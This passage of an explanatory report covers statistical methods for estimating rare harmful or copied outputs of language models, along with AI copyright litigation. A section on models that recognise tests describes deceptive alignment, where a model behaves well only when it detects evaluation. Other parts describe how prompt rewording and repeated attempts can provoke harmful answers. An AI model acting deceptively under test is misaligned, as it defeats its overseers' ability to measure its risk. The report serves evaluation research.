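This is exactly one in 10,000. Another ten draws might yield A four times and B once, for an estimate of 0.000125. Ten draws from the original model would almost certainly have contained no harmful answer at all. In general, the estimate is

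p ≈ average of h(x) × P_original(x) / P_substitute(x)

over the answers x drawn from the substitute, where h(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is not.

The method is correct on average as long as the substitute can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but a single estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the original has a third harmful answer, C, with a probability of 0.0009, which the substitute produces only once in a million draws. The true rate is now 0.001, but nearly every sample will miss C and give an estimate of about 0.0001. If C does appear in a sample of ten draws, it gets a weight of 900, and the estimate is about 90, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

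Angell and colleagues build their substitute from the model they are testing. They compare the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples (activations are the numbers it computes while processing text). They then shift the activations in the unsafe direction while the model writes. To reduce the risk of missing answers like C, they can mix in some of the original model's probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Estimates from 1,000 samples per request from the substitute generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

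This comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers in the 10,000 ordinary samples, because there was no positive rate to compare with. Ten thousand samples without a harmful answer show only that the rate is probably below 0.03%, so they cannot be used to check published estimates far below that, such as one of 5 × 10⁻¹².

### Estimating without finding a case

Angell and colleagues fix the request and let the answer vary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead vary the input and always take the model's most probable next token. They estimate how often a random input makes the model choose a particular token.

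The researchers used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each type, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once. They had obtained the true rates from 4.3 billion runs.

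Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The first finds input tokens that tend to raise the target's score and samples them more often, treating each position separately. The second moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time and favors inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, don't need to find any input that produces the target. The simpler one measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would reach zero. The more elaborate one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs.

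Recombination can give a positive estimate from a sample with no cases. Suppose the target appears when two numbers add up to more than 10, and three inputs give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5) and (3, 3). None of the sums exceeds 7. If we combine each first number with each second number, we get nine pairs. Only (6, 5) adds up to more than 10, so the estimated rate is one in nine. With 65,000 inputs, there are more than 4 billion combinations. But the estimate is right only if the two numbers vary independently. If a high first number always comes with a low second one, as in (6, 1), the target may never appear.

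Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The method that treats positions separately did best on the smaller models, and the one that searches for combinations did best on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on how tokens interact.

Wu and Hilton still want alternatives to importance sampling, because it fails whenever the search for a case fails. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that converts any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but that code's probability is easy to estimate at about one in 2²⁵⁶, because the codes behave as if they were random.

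### Later methods

Some estimates in that comparison were zero, which the scoring rule can't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates, which nobody would have in a real safety test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no cases and returned zero, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate the rate.

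Parulekar and Liu use multilevel splitting, which divides one rare event into several more common steps. If 10% of samples come somewhat close to the target, the tester discards the rest, makes varied copies of that 10%, and checks how many of the copies come closer still. If 10% pass at each of five steps, the rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and 1,000 samples per step can be enough to estimate it. Parulekar and Liu vary the model's activations instead of its input text, so some of their samples may not correspond to any possible text.

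The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, multilevel splitting had the best score on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason. These results all come from the same tiny models, and even the reference rates are uncertain, because a token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

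*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole answers. The method pauses the model partway through writing many answers, copies the partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm, and drops some of the others. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two look dangerous. The method might continue with 25 copies of each dangerous answer and 50 of the other 98. The 50 dangerous copies share the original two answers' total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of these copies end in harmful answers and nothing else does, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

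The original model writes every word, so there is no substitute model that could miss an answer like C. A poor guess about which partial answers are dangerous makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method gave estimates that, averaged over 40 runs, were within 5% of that rate. Estimates from single runs varied by more than the rate itself, and the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Guiding the method by the toxicity score alone made it less efficient than ordinary sampling.

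On three categories of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the best version's estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples. The researchers later widened the definition of harm and reused the samples. Under the widest definition, samples from the best versions gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate, while those from two methods that used a substitute model gave estimates about 60% too low. The substitute models had mainly produced answers that met the original definition.

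Most of these methods need access to a model's weights or activations, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need this access and tests it on ten open-weight and two frontier models, for prompts that make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Agents pose another difficulty because they act as well as write. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that importance sampling and multilevel splitting deliberately cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. It proposes training agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst failures.

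### Test prompts and users' prompts

Neither the rule of three nor any of these methods can correct for test prompts that differ from what users send. OpenAI's two results show how much the rates can differ. OpenAI says the plaintiffs conceded that only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million logged conversations were potentially relevant. If the 24 verbatim copies were among those, 2% to 12% of the relevant conversations contained one. In the study of 710 articles, the upper limit was 0.0044% of outputs, or 0.42% allowing for the strongest clustering.

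So the users' conversations seem to have been much more likely to produce copies than the expert's prompts. One likely reason is that users ask about well-known articles, while a random selection from the publishers' archives is mostly obscure ones. Users may also paste in part of an article. The plaintiffs' concession could have been too low, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of at least five to close even the smaller gap. The study is informative about randomly chosen articles, but it can't replace the count from the logs.

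Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of topic. Angell and colleagues used another model to rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective rewrite. A test that uses only one wording per request may miss such a version.

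They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, and the forecast was accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the second group had a close variant in the first. The second group was also only a little over twice as large. This was easier than forecasting how a model will respond to requests on subjects that nobody tested.

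Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on prompts that resemble real traffic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that OpenAI does this by simulating deployment, but that the simulation is too imprecise for very rare behaviors.

### Gaps in the tail

Jones and colleagues' forecast also assumes that the most dangerous queries continue a trend visible in the less dangerous ones. This is plausible for their test queries, which one model generated from the same kind of instruction. Even so, when they measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many but not all results followed the expected line.

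Copied text is a harder case because unmemorized passages can be more than a trillion times less probable than extractable ones, as Cooper and colleagues showed in a check with a newer novel. Suppose one article in 100,000 is memorized, and the model copies it half the time but copies each of the others with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. A test of 1,000 articles has a 99% chance of containing only unmemorized ones. Even if their scores fell on a perfectly straight line, the line would contain no information about the memorized article.

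A tester who suspects such a gap can look for the exceptional group directly, for example by choosing articles that appear many times in the training data. The tester can then weight the results as in a stratified sample.

### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. For copied text, the main risk is that the tested system differs from the product. An expert might, for example, test a model without the output filter that ChatGPT uses, or with different settings.

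A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. If such a model did something harmful once in 1,000 real uses but never in a test it could recognize, 3 million such tests with no harm would put the upper limit at one in a million, a thousand times too low. More tests of the same kind would move the limit further below the true rate.

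Wu and Hilton suggest testing on an input distribution broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could encounter in use. This distribution would include the inputs that trigger the harmful behavior, but they would be so rare that only a method for estimating very low probabilities could detect them. Wu and Hilton's own methods have worked only for single output tokens, in models with up to four layers and on inputs made of randomly chosen tokens.

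## What does a deliberately provoked output prove?

A tester can show that a model is able to produce a harmful output by making it do so once, without a representative sample of its use. The New York Times built its lawsuit against OpenAI partly on outputs obtained this way. The two sides have argued since about whether those outputs reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT or only the efforts of a determined tester.

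### Exhibit J

When The New York Times filed its complaint in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. According to Exhibit J (The New York Times, 2023), which contains these examples, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of each article and let the model write the rest. Large parts of GPT-4's text were identical to the published article.

The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) uses the exhibit to support two claims. Paragraph 98, in the copy republished by HackerNoon, alleges that GPT-4 outputs near copies of articles "when prompted to do so" because the model has memorized them, and that the memorized articles are themselves unauthorized copies. If so, one provoked output is evidence of a copy inside the model, even if no ordinary user ever sees such an output. Near its beginning, the complaint cites the same exhibit to show that OpenAI's and Microsoft's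 products can recite Times articles verbatim, and how much that costs the newspaper depends on how often it happens.

OpenAI replied in a January 2024 blog post that the complaint was "not telling the full story" (Metz, 2024). In a February motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and that the 100 examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts. It called the prompts deceptive and said they had exploited a bug and violated its terms of use. It also said the tester had to paste in parts of the articles, nearly all of which were already on several public websites.

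Calculating a rate would require knowing the number of attempts. If the tester made 50,000 attempts and the 100 examples were the only successes, the elicited rate was 0.2%. But OpenAI's "tens of thousands" is an allegation, and the Times may have picked its examples from a larger number of successes. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) started from Exhibit J and independently tested how easily GPT models reproduce Times articles.

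A model could not have produced such copies by luck, even in 50,000 attempts. Suppose a model that had never seen an article could guess each next token correctly half the time, which is generous. Its chance of guessing 50 tokens in a row at least once in 50,000 attempts would be about one in 20 billion.

The same calculation answers part of an objection Mike Masnick raises in Techdirt's *OpenAI's Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT's Copyright Case* (2024). He argues that the prompts left a near copy as almost the only possible answer. A prompt can do that only if the model has memorized the text, because the first part of an article doesn't contain the wording of the rest. Masnick also argues that liability should fall mainly on whoever writes such a prompt, as it falls on a reckless driver rather than the carmaker. This argument is about responsibility and could be right even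 if the model has memorized every article in the exhibit.

In March 2026, OpenAI urged Magistrate Judge Wang to order the Times to produce the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Complete records would show how many attempts failed and whether the tester chose the 100 articles beforehand or kept the ones that worked. The Times has continued to rely on the exhibit, and its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June, cites it in the same words as the original complaint.

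### Millions of prompts

The plaintiffs' experts have since run much larger experiments, with millions of prompts, and OpenAI's expert has run a smaller one. OpenAI describes two of these experiments in its September 2026 brief against the news publishers, and OpenAI describes a third in its brief against the book authors:

| Who ran the study | Prompts | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | over 9,400 | 19 articles, one from each news outlet | 2.3% of the articles' content on average |
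| Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | over 250 million | those publishers' articles | parts of under 2.6% of the articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |
| The authors' expert | over 5.3 million | the authors' books | longest passage 1,899 words |

Nearly all the prompts in the book study contained a passage from one of the books and told the model to continue it verbatim. The publishers' experts used some models that are not public, and settings available only through the API. OpenAI objects that no ordinary user would do such things. That is a reasonable objection to using the results to estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles, but a poor one to using them to show what the models have memorized, because ChatGPT's safeguards can hide that.

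The percentages look small partly because the experts divided by large totals. The longest book passage is only 0.62% of *A Game of Thrones*, but its 1,899 words fill about seven printed pages. The longest passage that OpenAI's expert found in the ChatGPT logs had 122 words. Whoever extracted the book passage may also have extracted others from the same book, since OpenAI's summary gives only the longest one and no total. If the three groups of publishers own nearly all of the 10.8 million works in the news cases, the 2.6% figure for articles means their experts may have extracted parts of as many as 280,000 works.

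OpenAI's own expert seems to have extracted more text per article than the publishers' experts did. If the articles are about equally long, the publishers' experts extracted at most 0.11% of all the text (2.6% × 4.4%), while OpenAI's expert extracted 2.3% in the study of 19 articles. One reason may be that OpenAI's expert used about 500 prompts per article, while the publishers' experts averaged only 23 (250 million prompts for 10.8 million articles). The experts may also have counted matches of different lengths.

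Chance could explain the difference too, because 19 articles are a very small sample. The average would also be 2.3% if the models had reproduced 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18. The sample also gives each outlet the same weight, although the Times owns more than half of the works. The 2.3% is therefore not an estimate for the 10.8 million works as a whole.

All these results are lower limits on memorization, since another prompt might have worked where these failed. PPC Land reports that OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% that experts extracted in an earlier lawsuit over Google Books, in which an appeals court found fair use. The comparison is about how much text a determined person could extract, and it doesn't indicate how much more the models have memorized.

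The plaintiffs' accounts of their experiments are mostly secret. The public version of the Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law* blacks out nearly everything about the models' outputs. The News Plaintiffs call regurgitation in response to users' prompts one of the two key issues in their case, and complain that OpenAI's conduct kept them from learning how much occurred. The outputs their experts provoked can't show that amount, because it depends on what users typed.

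The plaintiffs also withdrew a study in October 2026, but it did not measure memorization, so its withdrawal has no bearing on the extraction studies. *Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books*, by their expert Tuhin Chakrabarty, is about competition from AI-generated books. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked the court to exclude it, alleging that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it. The plaintiffs, Chakrabarty and his coauthors denied this in sworn declarations. According to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), the plaintiffs gave notice that they would no longer rely on the paper, and Judge Stein then granted the motion to exclude it without deciding who had funded it. OpenAI still presents the undisclosed funding as fact on its website.

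### Successes without failures

The music publishers suing Anthropic also had their own investigators prompt Claude, and they turned over nearly 5,000 of the resulting records. The publishers want to use these records to show that Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics sometimes failed. Anthropic wanted to know how often the guardrails had worked.

Lawyers can normally keep the details of their investigations secret. But in October 2025, Magistrate Judge van Keulen ruled that if the publishers present cases in which the guardrails failed, Anthropic must in fairness be able to present the number of times the guardrails did not fail. The publishers had to state how many of the 5 million sampled Claude records came from their own side, and how many of those did and did not contain lyrics. They also had to give overall figures for their investigation, but did not have to reveal all their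 prompts.

The two sides then disagreed about a separate set of 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching for the titles and lyrics of the 499 songs in the lawsuit. Anthropic wanted the same three figures for this set, arguing in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) that without them it lacks the "denominator" for any successes the publishers present. The publishers reply that the figures would be misleading because a keyword search does not produce a random sample. They say they will use this set only to show what other users received.

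The publishers are right that nobody can calculate a natural usage rate from these 15,000 records, because the search left out nearly all ordinary conversations. But Anthropic has a good reason to ask which records came from the investigators. If the set included all of the nearly 5,000 records the publishers produced, they would make up nearly a third of it, and anyone who treated the whole set as ordinary use would badly overestimate how often users ask for these lyrics.

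### From provoked outputs to a natural usage rate

Written as a formula, the natural usage rate is a sum over all kinds of prompt:

natural usage rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + w₃ × r₃ + …

Here w is the share of conversations that contain a given kind of prompt, and r is the chance that this kind of prompt produces the harmful output. An extraction test gives information about r for the prompts the tester chose, whereas a log sample estimates the whole sum.

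The following invented figures add up to the 24 copies in 20 million conversations that OpenAI's expert found:

| What the user does | Conversations in 20 million | Chance of a copy | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the opening of an article and asks for the rest | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Asks for the text of a particular article | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Asks about the news | 400,000 | 0.002% | 8 |
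| Anything else | about 19.6 million | 0% | 0 |

In natural use, the chatbot copies 0.00012% of the time. A tester who pastes in the openings of articles will report that it copies 60% of the time, while one who sends it 9,400 questions about the news has an 83% chance of finding no copies.

The elicited rate and the natural usage rate can also change separately. Suppose OpenAI halves the chance of a copy after a pasted opening. The first tester's rate falls from 60% to 30%, but the natural usage rate falls by only an eighth, from 24 copies to 21. Suppose instead that a popular website advises people to paste in openings, and 1,000 of every 20 million conversations contain one. The natural usage rate rises about 26-fold, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

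The formula also limits how common an effective kind of prompt can be. No kind of prompt can account for more copies than there are in total, so

w ≤ natural usage rate / r

If pasted openings produce the output 60% of the time, and the output appears in 0.00012% of conversations in normal use, then at most one conversation in 500,000 can contain such an opening. This supports OpenAI's claim that normal people don't use ChatGPT this way, as long as the log sample is sound. It applies only to the period the logs cover, since users may learn new habits.

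We can't put the results of the litigation studies into the formula, because they measure how much text or how many articles the experts extracted, not what share of the prompts worked. For the publishers' experts, we can estimate a rough range. If they extracted something from 280,000 articles with 250 million prompts, at least 0.11% of the prompts succeeded. If they spread the prompts evenly over all the articles, and every prompt about those 280,000 worked, the share was 2.6%. Both figures are far above the rate in the logs, but the same prompts might work less often in ChatGPT, which has an output filter and doesn't offer the same settings.

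### Who would try, and how hard

Matthew Sag, a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should look at outputs "under realistic conditions". His brief is one of many that outsiders have submitted in the OpenAI litigation. Judge Stein approved 56 of them on 6 November and had not ruled on fair use by 11 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

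What counts as realistic depends on who wants the output and how badly. If the best prompt that a persistent person can find works 1% of the time, that person has a 99.3% chance of getting the output at least once in 500 attempts. That chance doesn't depend on how common such prompts are among other users.

If a model rarely copies articles, that is a strong argument that publishers aren't losing many readers to the copies. One copy does a publisher little harm, so the loss depends mainly on how many copies users receive. Someone who must supply part of an article to get the rest can usually read the whole article more easily elsewhere. Masnick adds that a user without the original can't tell whether the output is accurate.

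However, a tool could spare users the effort. The publishers' brief lists custom versions of ChatGPT with names such as Bypass Paywall and Article Reader, according to PPC Land. The names suggest some demand, but such tools may fetch articles from the web rather than rely on memorized text.

If the dispute is about copies inside the model, the number of users doesn't matter, but each provoked output is evidence about only one article. Exhibit J can show that GPT-4 memorized parts of 100 of the 6 million articles that the Times asserts. Estimating how many of the others it memorized would require a random sample of them.

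Private data is different because the person harmed is usually not the user, and a single disclosure may be enough to harm them. Suppose a model reveals a particular woman's home address in one of every 1,000 answers to a certain question. Almost nobody asks about her, so the address almost never appears in ordinary use. But a violent former partner who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester's success in extracting the address is much better evidence of the danger to her than a low rate across all conversations.

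The tester still has to rule out that the address came from the prompt or a web search. The risk also depends on what the tester had to know. If the prompt works only when it includes most of a private email, the main danger comes from people who already have that email. If her name is enough, almost anyone could get the address.

The natural usage rate can be very misleading for dangerous instructions. Suppose ten of a chatbot's 100 million users want to build a weapon. Each makes 500 attempts to get instructions, and 1% of the attempts succeed. Together they receive about 50 dangerous answers, and probably all ten get at least one. If the chatbot's users hold 10 billion conversations in total during that time, the natural usage rate is one in 200 million, far below the rate of copied news articles in the ChatGPT logs. A single success may also equip many people, because whoever obtains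 the instructions can pass them on. Developers therefore have good reason to take even one provoked answer seriously.

But a provoked answer can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. An expert tester may put knowledge into the prompt that most attackers lack, much as the Times put the first part of each article into its prompts. The answer may also contain a mistake that only an expert would notice, or repeat what is in any textbook. OpenAI pointed out that the Times articles were already on public websites. That doesn't settle whether copying them was lawful, but if dangerous instructions are already public, a model that repeats them adds less to the risk. Testers can measure how much it adds by comparing what non-experts achieve with the model to what they achieve with a search engine alone.

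## How have courts and regulators treated rare outputs?

A company may argue in court that a few copies don't amount to infringement, that a tiny risk of copying gives nobody the right to sue, or that rare copying doesn't harm the market for the original. Judges have accepted some of these arguments and rejected others. As of 6 December 2026, none of the courts or regulators discussed below had set a rate at which harmful outputs become unlawful. The numbers in their decisions are only evidence about particular products.

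### Is one copy enough?

Copyright infringement has no minimum frequency. Under US law, someone who copies protected text without permission or a valid defence infringes the first time. Courts excuse trivial copying based on how much of a work someone took, not how often. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an extract of 11 words from a newspaper article may be protected if it expresses the author's own creativity. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions from the news logs are much longer, at 29 and 43 words.

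US damages don't depend on a rate either. Instead of proving a loss, a copyright owner can ask for statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court makes only one award per work, though it can consider the number of copies when it chooses the amount. The music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic covers the lyrics of 499 songs, so liability for all of them would cost between about $374,000 and $75 million, however many times Claude had output each lyric.

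In the news cases, the minimum statutory damages for 10.8 million works would be $8.1 billion. This assumes that training on them was unlawful and that each article counts as a separate work, as the publishers argue. The second assumption is open to dispute because the law treats the parts of a compilation as one work. If the 24 verbatim copies in the ChatGPT logs came from 24 different articles, the minimum would be $18,000. Much more money therefore depends on whether the training was lawful than on how often ChatGPT reproduces articles verbatim.

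Another US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), does count individual violations. Section 1202 prohibits removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms, and damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. When a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, they assumed that each of its 1.2 million users had received just one unlawful suggestion. At three violations per suggestion, they calculated 3.6 million violations and at least $9 billion in damages.

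GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favor in November 2025. It held that the memorized lyrics were copies inside the model, even though the model stores them only as probabilities. The judges compared ChatGPT's outputs with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They also held that a legal exception for text and data mining didn't cover these copies, because the exception permits copying for analysis and memorization goes beyond that.

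The Munich court found that the outputs infringed too, and held OpenAI responsible rather than its users because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics. Under German law, one infringement normally creates a presumption that there will be more, which justifies an injunction. A company can't avoid the injunction by showing that the lyrics appear only once in a million conversations. A court can fine it up to €250,000 per violation, but only if it was at fault, so its efforts to prevent violations matter. The judgment was open to appeal.

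A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes put versions of Getty's watermarks on its pictures, and Getty claimed this infringed its trade marks. Stability objected that Getty had obtained its examples with contrived prompts, such as captions copied from Getty's website. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith looked for evidence that real users in the UK had received watermarked images. She accepted that this had happened with early versions of the model. For two later versions, she found no evidence that even one UK user had received such an image, and Getty's claims about those versions failed.

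One real instance could thus be enough, but a plaintiff could not rely instead on a tester's ability to produce watermarks. This standard is hard to meet when a model is free to download, because people can run it on their own computers and no company has a log of the outputs. The judge described her findings of infringement as "historic and extremely limited in scope".

During the trial, Getty dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs. It continued to argue that the model itself was an infringing copy, but the judge disagreed because Stable Diffusion doesn't store Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. The Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about GPT models, but it had evidence that those models had memorized the nine lyrics.

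### Is the risk real enough to sue over?

A plaintiff in a US federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is likely enough to happen. In the leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court allowed only those 1,853 people to claim damages for the false label, because nobody outside the company had seen the others' files. If judges apply this reasoning to language models, text that a model has memorized but no user has received may not count as an injury.

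A risk of future harm doesn't normally support a claim for damages by itself, but it can support an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial. A substantial risk can have a low probability. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court heard an environmental group's challenge to a rule that would expose the group's members to more ultraviolet radiation. An expert put each member's lifetime risk of getting skin cancer from the rule at about one in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would be expected to get cancer, and the court let the case proceed. A company with a billion users could also expect many instances of harm at that rate, but a copyright plaintiff must show a risk to its own works.

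Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, faced this problem when they sued OpenAI in February 2024. They had published over 400,000 articles, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). The sites alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names and other copyright information from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. To show a risk of future copying, they cited a test by the plagiarism-detection company Copyleaks, in which nearly 60% of GPT-3.5's answers contained some plagiarized text.

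Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024. She considered it unlikely that ChatGPT would copy one of the plaintiffs' articles, given how much other material it had trained on, and noted that the plaintiffs' 60% figure came from an earlier version. That figure also covered copying from any source, so it provided little evidence about copying from their 400,000 articles. The size of the training data isn't conclusive either, because models memorize some texts far more readily than others, and the judge had no log sample or extraction study of these articles.

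Another judge in the same court soon disagreed about standing. In The Intercept's case against OpenAI, Judge Jed Rakoff found that removing copyright information causes the same kind of harm as copyright infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). On this view, the injury occurs when the company removes the information, whether or not ChatGPT ever repeats the article.

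Raw Story and AlterNet appealed. OpenAI (2025) argued that infringement was a poor analogy for what the publishers alleged, and that weaker incentives to create are not a concrete injury. On 4 December 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived the lawsuit (McDermott, 2026, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The court ruled 2–1 that the publishers had plausibly alleged a real injury (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). The trial court still has to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

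Frequency does not seem to have been the main issue in the appeal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* lists the publishers' first question as whether their harm was similar enough to an injury that courts have long recognized. Their request for discovery into how OpenAI had disseminated their articles applied only if the answer was no.

### The programmers' case against GitHub

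The programmers who sued over Copilot had more success than Raw Story, even though the rate in their case was low. In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar ruled that they could not seek damages because they had not identified a case of Copilot reproducing their own code, but he let them seek an injunction. Skadden's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Sheds Light* (2023) explains that he relied partly on GitHub's internal research into how often Copilot reproduces code. GitHub had reported that about 1% of suggestions contained a stretch of more than roughly 150 characters that matched the training code. The programmers had also given examples of Copilot reproducing well-known code by other people.

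A rate of about 1% helped to establish a substantial risk in one case, but a rate of nearly 60% did not in the other. Neither figure measured copying from the plaintiffs. Copilot had trained on all public code on GitHub, and a match with any of it counted towards the 1%. That figure may have been more persuasive because the programmers also gave examples and the research was GitHub's own. The difference probably also reflects how much speculation each judge was willing to accept at such an early stage.

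Research on frequency later counted against the programmers. They amended their complaint to include examples of Copilot reproducing their own code, but Judge Tigar read the DMCA to require identical copies and dismissed the DMCA claim with prejudice in June 2024. He noted that, according to a study the programmers had cited, Copilot rarely repeats memorized code in ordinary use, and does so mostly when a prompt contains long excerpts similar to the training code. On appeal, the defendants similarly argued that the programmers had not found matching suggestions in ordinary use.

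Both of Judge Tigar's uses of the research are defensible, since a rare event can still be a real risk. But the finding about ordinary use only weakly supports the second ruling, because Copilot could still have produced an identical copy of someone's code, even if it rarely does so.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026 for a different reason. Judge Eric Miller (2026) explained in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* that the programmers' own allegations showed that Copilot writes new code that never contained the information, rather than removing the information from an existing copy. On this reasoning, the programmers' DMCA claim would fail even if Copilot reproduced their code every day.

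The frequency of copying mattered, if at all, only to whether the programmers had standing to bring the claim. According to the summary by the court's staff, they did because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The court did not require a particular rate, and the complaint alleged only that Copilot would "sometimes" produce identical copies and that this became more likely as the model grew.

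Similar outputs may still be useful evidence in DMCA cases. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported the defendants, acknowledges in its *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarities between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed copyright information. The Ninth Circuit declined to consider whether GitHub and OpenAI had removed such information while preparing the training data, because the programmers had not properly preserved that argument. The Raw Story case is about this kind of removal, so the two appeal rulings don't directly conflict.

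### Does rarity support fair use?

When judges decide whether copying was fair use, they weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. If a model rarely regurgitates the books it was trained on, that can help the company on the purpose factor by suggesting that it copied the books to train the model rather than to distribute them. It can help even more on the market factor, since readers can't replace a book with copies they almost never receive.

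The first major rulings on generative AI did not address how much regurgitation is too much. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that Claude had memorized the plaintiffs' books, but they did not allege that any infringing copy had reached users. He held that the training was fair use and noted that infringing outputs would have made it a different case, but he did not have to decide whether very rare ones would have been enough.

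Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a case brought by thirteen authors. They argued, among other things, that Meta's Llama models could reproduce parts of their books. Chhabria rejected this argument, concluding that Llama could not generate enough of the text to matter. The models had produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, even with prompts designed to make them regurgitate.

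This finding concerns the longest passage that experts could extract and doesn't estimate how often users receive one. It was stronger evidence for Meta than a low rate in ordinary use would have been, because if nobody can get more than 50 words by trying, users can't do so by accident. But the finding depends on the quality of the experts' prompts, and it doesn't show that the models had memorized little. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen authors. That measure adds up many short passages, so the result is compatible with a limit of 50 words at a time.

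OpenAI could not rely on quite the same finding. By its own account, an expert for the authors suing it used millions of prompts to extract passages of up to 1,899 words, about 38 times the length found in *Kadrey*. OpenAI therefore has to argue that the outputs users receive matter more than those an expert can extract.

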